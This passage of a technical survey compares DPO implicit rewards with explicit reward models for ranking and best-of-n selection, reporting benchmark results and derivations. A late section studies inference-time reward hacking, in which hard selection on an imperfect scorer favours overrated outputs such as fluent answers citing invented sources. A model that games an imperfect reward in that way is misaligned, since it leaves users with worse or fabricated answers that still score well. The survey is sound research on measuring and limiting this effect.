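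Razin and colleagues attribute the 10.6-point gap on held-out chat pairs to a mild change of wording, since these pairs resemble the training pairs in meaning but use different words. Yet in the earlier comparison by Lin and colleagues, the gap on held-out UltraFeedback pairs averaged less than 2 points. One difference is that Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs instead of 2,000. An implicit reward that learns word by word may need more examples to cover the same range of answers. That would fit both results, but confirming it would take an experiment that varies only the amount of data.

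Implicit rewards were no worse than explicit models on new subjects. After training on chat, they ordered 72.0% of the mathematics and code pairs correctly, about 10 percentage points more than the explicit models. After training on mathematics, neither kind of scorer was much better than guessing on chat and code. The paper's theory predicts that explicit models should have no advantage on new subjects, but it doesn't predict a 10-point lead for implicit rewards. The researchers leave the reason for that lead to future work.

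### Other explanations for the gap

An older explanation is that implicit rewards require the model to learn a harder task. DPO raises the reward of a good completion by making the model more likely to write it, so the model seems to need to produce good answers as well as recognise them. For many tasks, recognising a correct answer is much easier than finding one. If this were the cause, implicit rewards should fall behind wherever solutions are hard to produce.

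Razin and colleagues show mathematically that the premise is wrong. Take any reference model and multiply the probability of every correct completion by the same factor, $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. If $Z(x)$ is the sum before rescaling, the implicit rewards are

$$\hat r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\delta-\beta\log Z(x)&\text{if }y\text{ is correct,}\\-\beta\log Z(x)&\text{if }y\text{ is incorrect.}\end{cases}$$

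The prompt offset cancels, so every correct completion scores $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. But the policy's chance of generating a correct answer is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. With $\delta=\beta$, if the reference model finds a solution once in a billion attempts, the policy finds one about 2.7 times in a billion, and its log-ratio still ranks perfectly. A larger $\delta$ allows a much larger increase, but any $\delta$ above zero is enough for perfect ranking.

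They then tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is a classic hard problem. They trained implicit and explicit reward models from Pythia-1B on 1,000 ten-point networks, each with one valid and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ordered 99.3% of the pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%. Given one attempt per network, the DPO-trained policy never generated a valid route, even for the networks it had trained on. This test could have missed a success rate well below 1%, but a rate that low couldn't explain 99.3% ranking accuracy. The result shows that learning to rank doesn't require learning to generate, though the two goals could still interfere with each other in ordinary text.

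Two other differences between the scorers could have caused the gap. An explicit reward uses the representation of the finished completion, while an implicit reward adds up terms from every position, including early ones where the meaning isn't yet clear. The team therefore trained explicit reward models on the representations at all positions, and the gap remained. They note that early positions could still distort an implicit reward when the last word reverses the meaning of an answer.

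The other difference is that only the implicit reward uses a reference model. Razin and colleagues tried implicit rewards without it, using the policy's log-probability alone, and the gap again remained, so the reference model doesn't explain why implicit rewards are less accurate than explicit ones. An ordinary DPO policy still needs its reference model for scoring, because it was trained using the log-ratio between the two models.

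Evidence from another type of scorer, a plain language model, also supports the main explanation. The model reads the prompt and the completion, followed by a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its reward is the probability of "Yes". Razin and colleagues trained such scorers and found that, like the explicit models, they had perfect accuracy on the paraphrases in the simple test and were more accurate than implicit rewards on reworded text. A language model can thus be a robust scorer without an added head, and the weakness of implicit rewards comes from using the probability of the completion's own words as the score.

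### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

RewardBench compares many published scorers, including explicit reward models and DPO-trained policies, on chat, safety and reasoning. Razin and colleagues cite it as one of the works that observed implicit rewards generalising worse than explicit ones. But Lin and colleagues point out that such a benchmark doesn't control what each model was trained on. A published DPO model may rank completions poorly because its developers used different data, or because they chose its settings to make a good chatbot rather than a good scorer.

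Lin and colleagues avoided that problem by testing their own matched Gemma-2B models on RewardBench. When trained on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward averaged 61.6% and the explicit model 68.5%. With UltraFeedback, the averages were 63.8% and 69.4%. With Arena, the implicit reward did better, averaging 60.1% to the explicit model's 56.3%, mostly because it scored 73.6% to 62.0% on the reasoning pairs.

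After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward in this comparison correctly ordered 71.7% of the reasoning pairs, against 83.0% for the explicit model. Razin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback but found implicit rewards well ahead on mathematics and code. The two teams used different models, amounts of data and test sets. Until someone explains the disagreement, we can't count on implicit rewards to do better than explicit ones on unfamiliar subjects.

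*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original benchmark and closer to best-of-n. In five of its six subject areas, the scorer has to pick the one correct completion out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Most of the 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, so a scorer is less likely to have been trained on them. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original.

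The team also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model does in best-of-n sampling. For each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, they drew 16 completions from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model. They then scored the completion that each of 113 reward models ranked highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and on this best-of-16 test had a correlation of 0.87. The benchmark's subset on factual errors was the most predictive, and its mathematics subset was especially good at predicting results on mathematics and coding.

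A correlation this high partly reflects how different the 113 reward models were. Among the examples the paper lists in detail, a model that scored 6.1 on the benchmark produced a best-of-16 average of 20.8, and one that scored 68.7 produced 52.4. But another that scored 60.0 produced 53.6. The benchmark reliably separates bad reward models from good ones, but a difference of a few points between two decent models may not predict which one selects better completions.

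It's also unclear whether the correlation holds for implicit rewards. The paper doesn't list all 113 models, but the ones the team trained were ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models, and none of the scorers it names is an implicit reward. The RewardMATH results suggest that an implicit reward with a good benchmark score could still do badly on a particular generator's wording, so the 0.87 figure needs a separate check before it is applied to implicit rewards.

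Malik and colleagues found another reason to test a scorer on the completions it will rank. They collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and compared how different reward models ranked them. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or its family, higher than other reward models did. The tendency was slight but statistically significant, and it held when the team separated the reward models by training data. This preference can raise or lower measured accuracy on a benchmark that mixes answers from many sources. In best-of-n, all the candidates usually come from one generator, so the preference has little effect on their ranking.

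### A test on one's own data

A team can't predict its own implicit reward's accuracy from the published averages, because the results vary so much with the training data and the test pairs. The team can measure that accuracy directly on pairs drawn from its own generator.

1. Take prompts that resemble real use and that the policy has not trained on. Draw two completions of each from the generator in use, with the same temperature and other settings as in deployment.
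2. Have people choose the better completion without seeing the scores and with the order shuffled. Where an objective check exists, use that instead. Ask a second person to label some of the pairs again, to measure how often the labellers agree.
3. Compute the share of pairs that the implicit reward puts in the labelled order, counting a tie as half. If possible, do the same for an explicit reward model trained on the same preference data, and for a trivial rule such as preferring the longer completion.
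4. Rewrite both completions of every pair so that the meaning stays the same and as few words as possible do. Score the rewritten pairs against the original labels.

The last step needs no new labels, but someone should read a sample of the rewritten texts. Razin and colleagues rejected only one paraphrase in their check, and it came from a question with a single correct answer, where changing the words changes the answer. Paraphrasing is also a poor test for tasks where quality depends on the exact wording, such as poetry or code.

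If rewriting the completions lowers accuracy much more for the implicit reward than for the explicit model, the implicit reward is probably relying on particular words. It helps to rewrite only the better completion in some pairs and only the worse one in others. A large difference in accuracy between the two groups means the scorer is responding to the style of the rewriting, regardless of the answer's quality.

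The number of pairs determines how small a difference the test can detect. With 400 pairs and an accuracy of 65%, the 95% margin of error is about ±5 points, which is small enough to tell a useful scorer from guessing but too large to detect a 3-point gap between two scorers. Running both scorers on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise, because only the pairs that exactly one scorer gets right affect the measured gap. If those make up 20% of the total, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,000 pairs.

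Random pairs also include many easy comparisons between a good completion and a poor one, whereas best-of-n depends on the order near the top of the ranking. The team should therefore draw a full pool of $n$ completions for some prompts and label the two that the implicit reward ranks highest. Accuracy will usually be lower on these pairs than on random ones, since the completions are more alike and both already have high implicit rewards.

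## Results when implicit rewards choose the completions

Pairwise accuracy is only indirect evidence of how good the completion chosen by best-of-n will be. Several teams have tested selection directly by using a log-ratio to choose a completion from a pool and then checking it. Math problems suit these tests because the chosen solution can be checked against a known final answer.

### Scoring a solution before it is finished

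An *outcome reward model* scores a finished solution. A *process reward model* scores each step, so it can catch a single bad step in the middle, but its training normally needs a label for every step. Math-Shepherd produces these labels by generating several continuations from each step and checking how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, this takes 80 generations per problem.

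Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, show that a log-ratio trained only on finished solutions can also score partial ones. Let $y_{\le t}$ be the first $t$ tokens of a solution. Its partial score is the log-ratio of those tokens alone:

$$q_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t}|x)}.$$

Suppose the reference model now completes the solution with an ending $z$. The probability ratio of the whole solution is the ratio for the first $t$ tokens times the ratio for $z$. Its average over the reference model's possible endings is

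$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\hat r/\beta}\big]=e^{q_t/\beta}\sum_z\pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x,y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(z|x,y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z|x,y_{\le t})}=e^{q_t/\beta}.$$

The reference probabilities cancel, and the policy's probabilities for all endings sum to 1. The partial score is therefore a kind of average of the final implicit reward that gives more weight to high rewards. For example, suppose $\beta=1$ and the reference model is equally likely to finish with an implicit reward of 2 or 0. The partial score is then $\log\big((e^2+1)/2\big)$, or 1.43, between the mean of 1 and the maximum of 2.

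The reward for a single step is the change in $q$ over that step, which is the log-ratio of the step's own tokens. A prompt offset can't affect this reward, because it would shift $q$ equally before and after the step.

This identity holds for any two language models, however badly trained. It guarantees that the partial scores are consistent with the final ones, but if the final scores misrank solutions, the partial scores contain the same error. The average also assumes that the reference model writes the ending, but a stronger or weaker generator might finish the same solution differently.

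### Training on pairs or on single solutions

Yuan and colleagues trained implicit rewards starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also served as the reference model. They sampled eight solutions from this model for each of 33,000 mathematics problems and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They trained with four objectives. DPO and NCA (noise contrastive alignment) use pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution, while KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) and cross-entropy use single labelled solutions.

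The cross-entropy loss for a solution with label $l$, which is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it isn't, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}=-\,l\log\sigma(\hat r)-(1-l)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big).$$

This loss treats $\sigma(\hat r)$ as the probability that the solution is correct, so adding a constant to every score changes the loss. The labels therefore constrain the absolute level of the scores, which a pairwise loss does not.

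The level still can't fully match the labels, because the policy's probabilities must sum to 1. If the reference model solves a problem half the time, the policy can at most double the total probability of the correct solutions. The log-ratio, averaged over the correct solutions that the reference model writes, is then at most $\log 2$, or 0.69. With the team's $\beta$ of 0.05, that corresponds to a predicted 51% chance of being correct. Training can, however, lower the scores of incorrect solutions without limit.

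### Best-of-n on MATH-500

The team tested the scorers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Three models generated 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem. The process reward models, including the implicit ones, scored each solution by its lowest step reward, so the test doesn't show how well selection by the log-ratio of the whole solution would have worked. The table gives the percentage of problems where the chosen solution was correct.

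| Scorer | Mistral-7B, n = 64 | Llama-3.1-8B, n = 64 | Llama-3.1-70B, n = 64 | Average over all three n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Implicit, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| Implicit, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Explicit process, RLHFlow (Mistral data) | 30.2 | 50.6 | 71.2 | 49.1 |
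| Explicit process, RLHFlow (DeepSeek data) | 25.2 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 49.1 |
| Explicit process, Math-Shepherd (retrained) | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| Explicit process, AutoPSV (retrained) | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
| Explicit outcome, EurusRM-7B | 20.4 | 51.8 | 72.2 | 46.9 |
| Explicit outcome, Skywork | 23.4 | 48.2 | 72.0 | 46.8 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, log-probability | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |

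The implicit reward trained with DPO has the highest average, but it leads the best explicit scorers by only 1.3 points, and each individual result, measured on 500 problems, has a standard error of about 2 points. At $n=64$, it comes first only for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model that wrote its training solutions.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using a log-ratio. Most of the explicit scorers are published models trained on other data. Yuan and colleagues retrained two process reward methods, Math-Shepherd and AutoPSV, on their own problems, and DPO beat both. But they didn't train an ordinary explicit outcome reward model on the same correct and incorrect solutions, which would have isolated the log-ratio's effect.

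Ranking completions by the untrained model's log-probabilities, which needs no reward training, raises the average from 39.1% to 45.8% (last row of the table). This is about the same as the average with KTO, and the average with DPO is 4.6 points higher.

The strength of the untrained model may also explain why the DPO scorer worked without its reference model. Using the trained policy's log-probabilities alone, the scorer got 27.8%, 57.6% and 73.2% at $n=64$, almost the same as with the full log-ratio. Yuan and colleagues suggest that dividing by the reference model's probability can lower the score of good steps when that model already gives them a high probability. They recommend dropping the reference model only when it is already strong. Other experiments show that dropping it can ruin the selection.

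The implicit reward's main advantage was in training, where Math-Shepherd took about 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version, including the computation to produce its step labels. Scoring with the implicit reward, which used two models, was slower. With the 7-billion-parameter generator, scoring took about twice as long as generating the solutions, partly because the team used fast software for generation and ordinary software for scoring. With the 70-billion-parameter generator, scoring added only 22% to the generation time.

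### Voting needs the level

For problems with a short final answer, the simplest alternative to best-of-n is *majority voting*, which returns the most common answer and needs no scorer. The KTO and cross-entropy rewards did worse than majority voting when they chose a single solution. They did better than majority voting when the team combined scoring with voting, adding up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and returning the answer with the highest total.

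Unlike best-of-n, this combined rule can pick a different answer when the same offset is added to every score for a prompt. Suppose three solutions scoring 1 each give answer A, and a fourth scoring 4 gives answer B. B wins by 4 to 3, but if 1 is added to every score, A wins by 6 to 5. Cross-entropy was the most effective objective with this rule, possibly because it supervises the level of the scores, but the team didn't test that explanation.

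### A later explicit rival

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also trains a process reward model from final answers alone, but the model is an explicit classifier. The method labels every step of a correct solution "right" and every step of an incorrect one "wrong". Many of these labels are false, since a wrong solution often begins with correct steps. The classifier therefore has a third output, a "buffer" probability for doubtful cases. Training includes this probability only at random, to stop the model from putting everything in the buffer. The last step has no buffer and counts for more in the loss because it is most closely tied to the outcome.

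ProcessBench tests how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on incorrect and correct solutions. EurusPRM, an implicit process reward model from Yuan's team, scored 31.3, compared with 53.0 for FreePRM. On grade-school problems, EurusPRM accepted 44.0% of the correct solutions, while FreePRM accepted 88.6%.

This is a large gap, but it doesn't show that EurusPRM would choose worse completions. A system flags an error by comparing each step's score with a threshold, so ProcessBench results depend on the values of the scores as well as their order. FreePRM's result rises until the threshold reaches 0.9, then falls sharply. Explicit classifiers can also do poorly on this test. A Qwen2.5-Math-7B classifier trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels scored only 28.9. Sun and colleagues compare FreePRM with majority voting and explicit scorers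 in best-of-n tests on MATH-500. With eight solutions per problem, FreePRM beat majority voting by up to 11.2 points.

### Pruning unfinished completions with TreeBoN

Best-of-n spends most of its computation on completions it throws away. A scorer that works on unfinished text can stop the bad ones early and use the saved tokens on better ones. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses DPO log-ratios to score unfinished completions.

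In the standard setting, the generator first writes 128 openings, each a quarter of the maximum length. The system ranks them by log-ratio and keeps the top 32. The generator continues each of these in four ways, giving 128 candidates again, and the process repeats until the completions reach full length. An explicit reward model then chooses the final completion. The generator writes as many tokens as in ordinary best-of-128, but concentrates them on the promising openings.

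The generator was a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on example answers. The DPO model's developers trained it from the same checkpoint, using preferences from the explicit reward model that makes the final choice. The pruning and the final choice therefore reflect much the same preferences.

The team compared several ways of scoring the openings, using 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged TreeBoN's answers against those of ordinary best-of-128 with the explicit reward model. Each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points.

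| Score used for pruning | Win rate at 384 tokens |
|---|---|
| Sum of token log-ratios | 61.5% |
| Sum with the $k$-th token weighted by $1/k$ | 62.1% |
| Sum with weights that shrink by 5% per token | 57.0% |
| Mean log-ratio per token | 59.1% |
| Sum of the DPO model's log-probabilities | 21.7% |
| Mean log-probability (SimPO's formula) | 22.0% |

Qiu and colleagues chose the $1/k$ weights, which emphasise the beginning of the text. In an opening of 96 tokens, the first ten carry 57% of the total weight. But the win rates of the weighted and plain sums differ by only 0.6 points, which doesn't establish that the weighting is better. The plain sum and the mean differ by more, 2.4 points, even though they should rank candidates identically at any given stage, where all candidates have the same length except those that end early.

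Dropping the reference model badly hurt results here, unlike in Yuan's mathematics experiments. The most probable opening for a general instruction may be predictable without being good. In mathematics, a predictable step is more likely to be correct, so log-probability alone is a better guide.

The explicit reward model also worked poorly for pruning. When TreeBoN used it instead of the log-ratio, the win rate at 384 tokens was 51.7%, about the same as ordinary best-of-128. The reward model's developers trained it on complete responses. Qiu and colleagues found that, for another reward model trained this way, scores for the first third of a response barely correlated with scores for the whole response.

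### When the log-ratio makes the final choice

Qiu and colleagues also removed the tree and used the log-ratio to choose from 128 finished completions. This is the most direct comparison of implicit and explicit rewards on general instructions. The table gives the win rate against best-of-128 with the explicit reward model, for the original DPO model and a similar one from Salesforce.

| Maximum length in tokens | Original: plain sum | Original: $1/k$ weights | Salesforce: plain sum | Salesforce: $1/k$ weights |
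|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 64.9% | 58.5% | 61.6% | 60.1% |
| 384 | 51.3% | 52.2% | 56.0% | 56.9% |
| 576 | 43.1% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| 768 | 39.3% | 53.2% | 54.9% | 54.9% |

The implicit reward did best with a 192-token limit, which may have put the explicit reward model at a disadvantage by cutting off many answers. At higher limits, the original DPO model's plain sum became clearly worse than the explicit reward, while the Salesforce model stayed slightly ahead. The weighting fixed most of this problem, which suggests that the later tokens of long answers were distorting the sum. Qiu and colleagues warn that the implicit reward can only compare responses of the same length.

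An implicit reward can match an explicit one at choosing completions, but two DPO models with the same origins gave very different results on long answers, so a team would have to test its own model at the answer lengths it intends to use.

### Sampling the trained policy instead

In these AlpacaFarm tests, the generator was the reference model, from which DPO training had started. An obvious alternative to choosing among its completions by log-ratio is to draw one completion from the DPO-trained policy. Statistical rejection sampling with this log-ratio can reproduce the trained policy, and best-of-$n$ also favors completions that DPO training made more likely. Some of best-of-$n$'s improvement over a single reference draw may therefore be the ordinary benefit of preference training, obtained by generating $n$ completions instead of one.

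The four-completion example from earlier shows the size of this effect when the log-ratios are exactly right.

| Method | Generations | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| One draw from the reference model | 1 | 1.35 |
| Best-of-3 from the reference model | 3 | 1.87 |
| One draw from the trained policy | 1 | 1.85 |
| Best-of-3 from the trained policy | 3 | 2.46 |

Selecting from three reference-model completions only matches taking one completion from the trained policy. When three completions can be generated, it is better to draw them all from the trained policy and rank those. A fair evaluation of the log-ratio as a selector should therefore compare it with the trained policy at equal compute, as well as with the reference model.

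Real policies can behave very differently from this ideal one. When Yuan and colleagues used their DPO-trained scorer to solve MATH-500 problems itself, it got 25.8% right, compared with 45.2% for the model it started from. But using the same scorer to choose among four solutions from the starting model gave 54.0%, so best-of-n was clearly not imitating the trained policy. One possible reason is that training moved probability to bad solutions that the starting model almost never generates. Those solutions would lower the policy's own accuracy, but the scorer couldn't choose them because they wouldn't be in the starting model's pool.

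The objectives ranked in nearly the opposite order when judged on selecting completions rather than writing them. KTO produced the worst selector but the only policy that improved on the starting model, at 46.6%. A team therefore can't infer how well a policy will rank completions from how well it writes them.

Qiu and colleagues came closer to an equal-compute test on general instructions. They compared TreeBoN with beam search on the Salesforce DPO model. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and repeatedly extends the most probable ones. TreeBoN had half as many candidates, to allow for the compute its scoring used, and won 55.3% of comparisons at 192 tokens and 58.0% at 384. But beam search looks for the most probable text rather than sampling, and TreeBoN also used an explicit reward model at the end. Neither team compared log-ratio selection among the reference model's completions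 with best-of-n from the trained policy at equal compute.

### Self-labelling

An implicit reward can also rank the trained policy's own completions to provide data for another round of training. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* calls this method DICE. For each prompt, the current policy generates several completions. The completion with the highest implicit reward becomes the chosen one, the completion with the lowest becomes the rejected one, and DPO trains on these pairs. The current policy becomes the reference model for the new round.

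It isn't obvious what the policy can learn from its own scores. In the ideal case, the first round gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. A second round that uses $\pi_1$ as the reference model and its exact implicit reward as the reward gives

$$\pi_2\propto\pi_1\,\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}.$$

The first round would have produced this same policy with half the $\beta$. Self-labelling then adds no information about people's preferences and only applies the same reward more strongly. Real training is less exact, so a second round on fresh completions may also correct some of the first round's errors. Comparing self-labelling with a first round at a lower $\beta$ would separate the two effects.

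Applying an imperfect reward more strongly also amplifies its faults. In DICE's first round, the chosen completions were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. With a length penalty of 0.023 per character, they were on average 21 characters shorter. DICE also mixed some of the original labelled pairs into each round so that training didn't depend entirely on the model's own labels.

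The team started from two published DPO models and used about 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, both in this mixture and as a source of prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose by 8.0 points for the model based on Zephyr and by 9.4 points for the one based on Llama 3.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of labelling with alternatives, including prompting the language model to judge how good each of its own completions is. The team trained Mistral-7B for three rounds, with 4,000 prompts and four completions per prompt in each round, and measured the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

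| Source of the labels | Before training | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The model as a judge | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| The model's implicit reward | 10.7% | 14.2% |
| An external explicit reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| Implicit reward and judge, trained to agree | 10.8% | 24.9% |

The implicit reward produced better labels than the judge and nearly as good as the external reward model's, and it required no further preference labels. The gain is much smaller than DICE's, but the models, data and length corrections all differ.

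When the judge supplied the labels, the implicit reward and the judge disagreed on about half of all pairs, even though both came from the same model. Zhou and colleagues found that their Mistral-7B judge was right on only about 50% of the RewardBench pairs they used. A judge that guesses at random disagrees with any other scorer half the time, so we can infer little about the implicit reward from the disagreement.

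The paper's own method, in the last row of the table, adds a loss that penalises disagreement between the two scorers and runs DPO only on pairs where they agree. It also relabels the pairs throughout training instead of once per round. Removing either the loss or the filter from the third round lowered the final win rate by 2 to 2.5 points. Checking for agreement can't catch errors that both scorers make, such as favouring long answers. The average response doubled in length over the three rounds, and the length-corrected win rate only partly corrects for this.

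### Selecting training pairs by their reward gap

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, use implicit rewards to select a smaller training set from pairs that are already labelled. For each pair, they use an existing DPO model to compute the implicit reward of the chosen completion minus that of the rejected one. They keep the pairs with the smallest gaps.

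The argument for selecting pairs with small implicit reward gaps comes from the gradient of the DPO loss, which weights each pair by $\sigma(-\text{gap})$. A pair with a gap of 0 has a weight of 0.5, while one with a gap of 3 has a weight of 0.05, so a model learns little from a pair it already separates widely. However, the model that computes the gaps is usually not the one the team then trains, and a pair that is difficult for one may be easy for the other.

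This method ranks pairs from many prompts together without needing the missing offset. Both completions in a pair answer the same prompt, so the offset cancels within each pair before pairs are compared across prompts. Dividing each reward by its completion's length would bring the offset back, but Qi and colleagues report that the method also works without length normalisation.

The method for selecting preference pairs was tested on four datasets by training both explicit reward models and DPO policies. With 10% of the data, it beat five other selection methods, and in more than 67.5% of cases it also beat training on the full dataset. The best share of the data to keep was between 10% and 15%.

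The ranking uses the signed gap, so the pairs at the very top are those where the implicit reward contradicts the label. Some of these are hard examples that a model can learn a lot from, but others are labelling mistakes. On a noisy dataset, a small selection could contain a high proportion of mistakes, so a sample of the negative-gap pairs is worth reading before training.

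## Choosing n when the scorer makes mistakes

When the scorer makes mistakes, increasing n, the number of completions drawn, can raise the expected quality of the selected completion at first and then lower it, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a completion that the scorer badly overrates. If the scorer were perfect, drawing more completions would never lower expected quality.

### What a larger n buys

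If the scorer itself is the judge and there are no ties, the best of $n$ draws beats one more draw with probability $n/(n+1)$. The earlier formula for the best-of-n policy also gives its KL divergence from the reference model. Let $u$ be a completion's score quantile, the share of the reference model's completions that score lower. Best-of-n makes the completion about $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as likely as it is under the reference model, and this factor is also the density of the selected completion's quantile.

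The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor for the winner. Since the winner's $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, the result is

$$\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| $n$ | Win rate, judged by the scorer | KL formula | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 4% |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 15% |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 | 47% |
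| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 | 92% |

Beyond $n=16$, the win rate can rise only slightly, while each doubling of $n$ still adds almost 0.7 to the divergence. Neither number measures quality, since a scorer that ranked completions alphabetically would produce the same table.

Stiennon and colleagues presented the KL formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed in 2024 that it is only an upper bound, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) explains. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) describes the equality as folklore that Beirami's team corrected. The derivation above treats quantiles as continuous, but a language model has a finite set of completions, some of which can have substantial probability.

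Suppose a prompt has only two completions, each with probability 0.5. Best-of-4 returns the better one 15 times in 16, so the true divergence is 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. With $n=64$, the formula gives 3.17, but the true value can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69. The formula should be much closer to the true value for long answers, where even the most likely completion is rare.

### How selection favours overrated completions

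*Over-optimisation*, also called reward hacking, means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score rises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the highest-scoring completion tends to be one whose scoring error happened to be large and positive.

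Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a question are mediocre, with a true quality of 1, and 39% are good, with a true quality of 2. The scorer rates both kinds correctly. The remaining 1% are fluent but cite an invented source. Their true quality is 0, but the scorer gives them 3.

Best-of-n returns an invented source whenever the pool contains one, which has probability $1-0.99^n$. It returns a mediocre answer only if all $n$ are mediocre, which has probability $0.6^n$. The average true quality is therefore $2\times0.99^n-0.6^n$.

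| $n$ | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 1.91 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| 16 | 2.15 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 2.47 | 1.05 |
| 256 | 2.92 | 0.15 |

Quality peaks at $n=6$, and from $n=37$ onward the selected answer is worse on average than a single random draw. Yet the scorer correctly orders 96% of the pairs whose true quality differs. Restoring a missing prompt offset wouldn't help, because it would shift the scores of all completions for a prompt equally and leave the ordering errors in place.

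Gao, Schulman and Hilton published an early systematic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, and selected completions with the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

Khalaf and colleagues used the same design with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia generator. They trained 44-million-parameter scorers on between 10,000 and 80,000 labelled pairs, with either 0% or 25% label noise, and used each to rank 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the gold reward rose and then fell as $n$ grew. These scorers were about 30 times smaller than the generator, so the test was harsher than most practical uses.

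Aminian and colleagues compared a strong and a weak reward model on completions from OLMo 2 1B, using a language model to judge quality. Quality declined at large $n$ with the weak reward model. None of these experiments used an implicit reward, so they don't show at what $n$ an implicit reward would start to lower quality.

### Squared error or pairwise error

Two papers co-written by Adam Block reach different conclusions about whether best-of-n is a good way to use an imperfect scorer, because they start from different assumptions. Huang, Block and colleagues argued in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that best-of-n is suboptimal. Sriraman and Block argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) that it is close to optimal when $n$ is well chosen.

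According to Sriraman and Block, the earlier paper assumes that the score $s$ is close to the true reward $r$ in average squared error, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(s(x,y)-r(x,y))^2]$, and measures the expected true reward of the selected completion. In this setting, best-of-n loses more true reward than necessary. A more complicated method does better by penalising movement away from the reference model with the $\chi^2$ divergence, which grows with the square of the probability ratio. In the earlier paper's experiments, however, best-of-n with a tuned $n$ mostly did better than the new method, or did as well with fewer samples.

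The 2026 paper assumes instead that the *pairwise error* $\varepsilon$ is small. This is the probability that the score and the true reward disagree about which of two random completions is better, with a tie in only one of them counting as half a disagreement. It measures the win rate against the reference model, judged by the true reward. To say how good a result is possible, it compares best-of-n with some better policy, $\pi_{\text{goal}}$. How hard it is to imitate this policy by sampling from the reference model depends on

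$$\mathcal{E}_M=\sum_y\max\big(0,\;\pi_{\text{goal}}(y|x)-M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big),$$

the probability that remains out of reach if no completion can become more than $M$ times as likely. In the earlier four-completion example, a policy that always returns C, which has a reference probability of 0.05, has $\mathcal{E}_4=0.8$ and $\mathcal{E}_{20}=0$.

Sriraman and Block prove that, up to a constant factor, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of that of $\pi_{\text{goal}}$ by at most

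$$n\,\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon+\mathcal{E}_{M},\qquad M=\frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

The second term shrinks as $n$ grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain what the better policy would return. The first term grows because best-of-n can make a completion up to $n$ times as likely as it is in a single draw. If the scorer misorders a share $\varepsilon$ of random pairs, it can misorder up to $n\varepsilon$ of the pairs in which one member is a best-of-n winner. In the invented-source example, 1% of draws are overrated, so overrated completions make up at most $n$ per cent of the winners.

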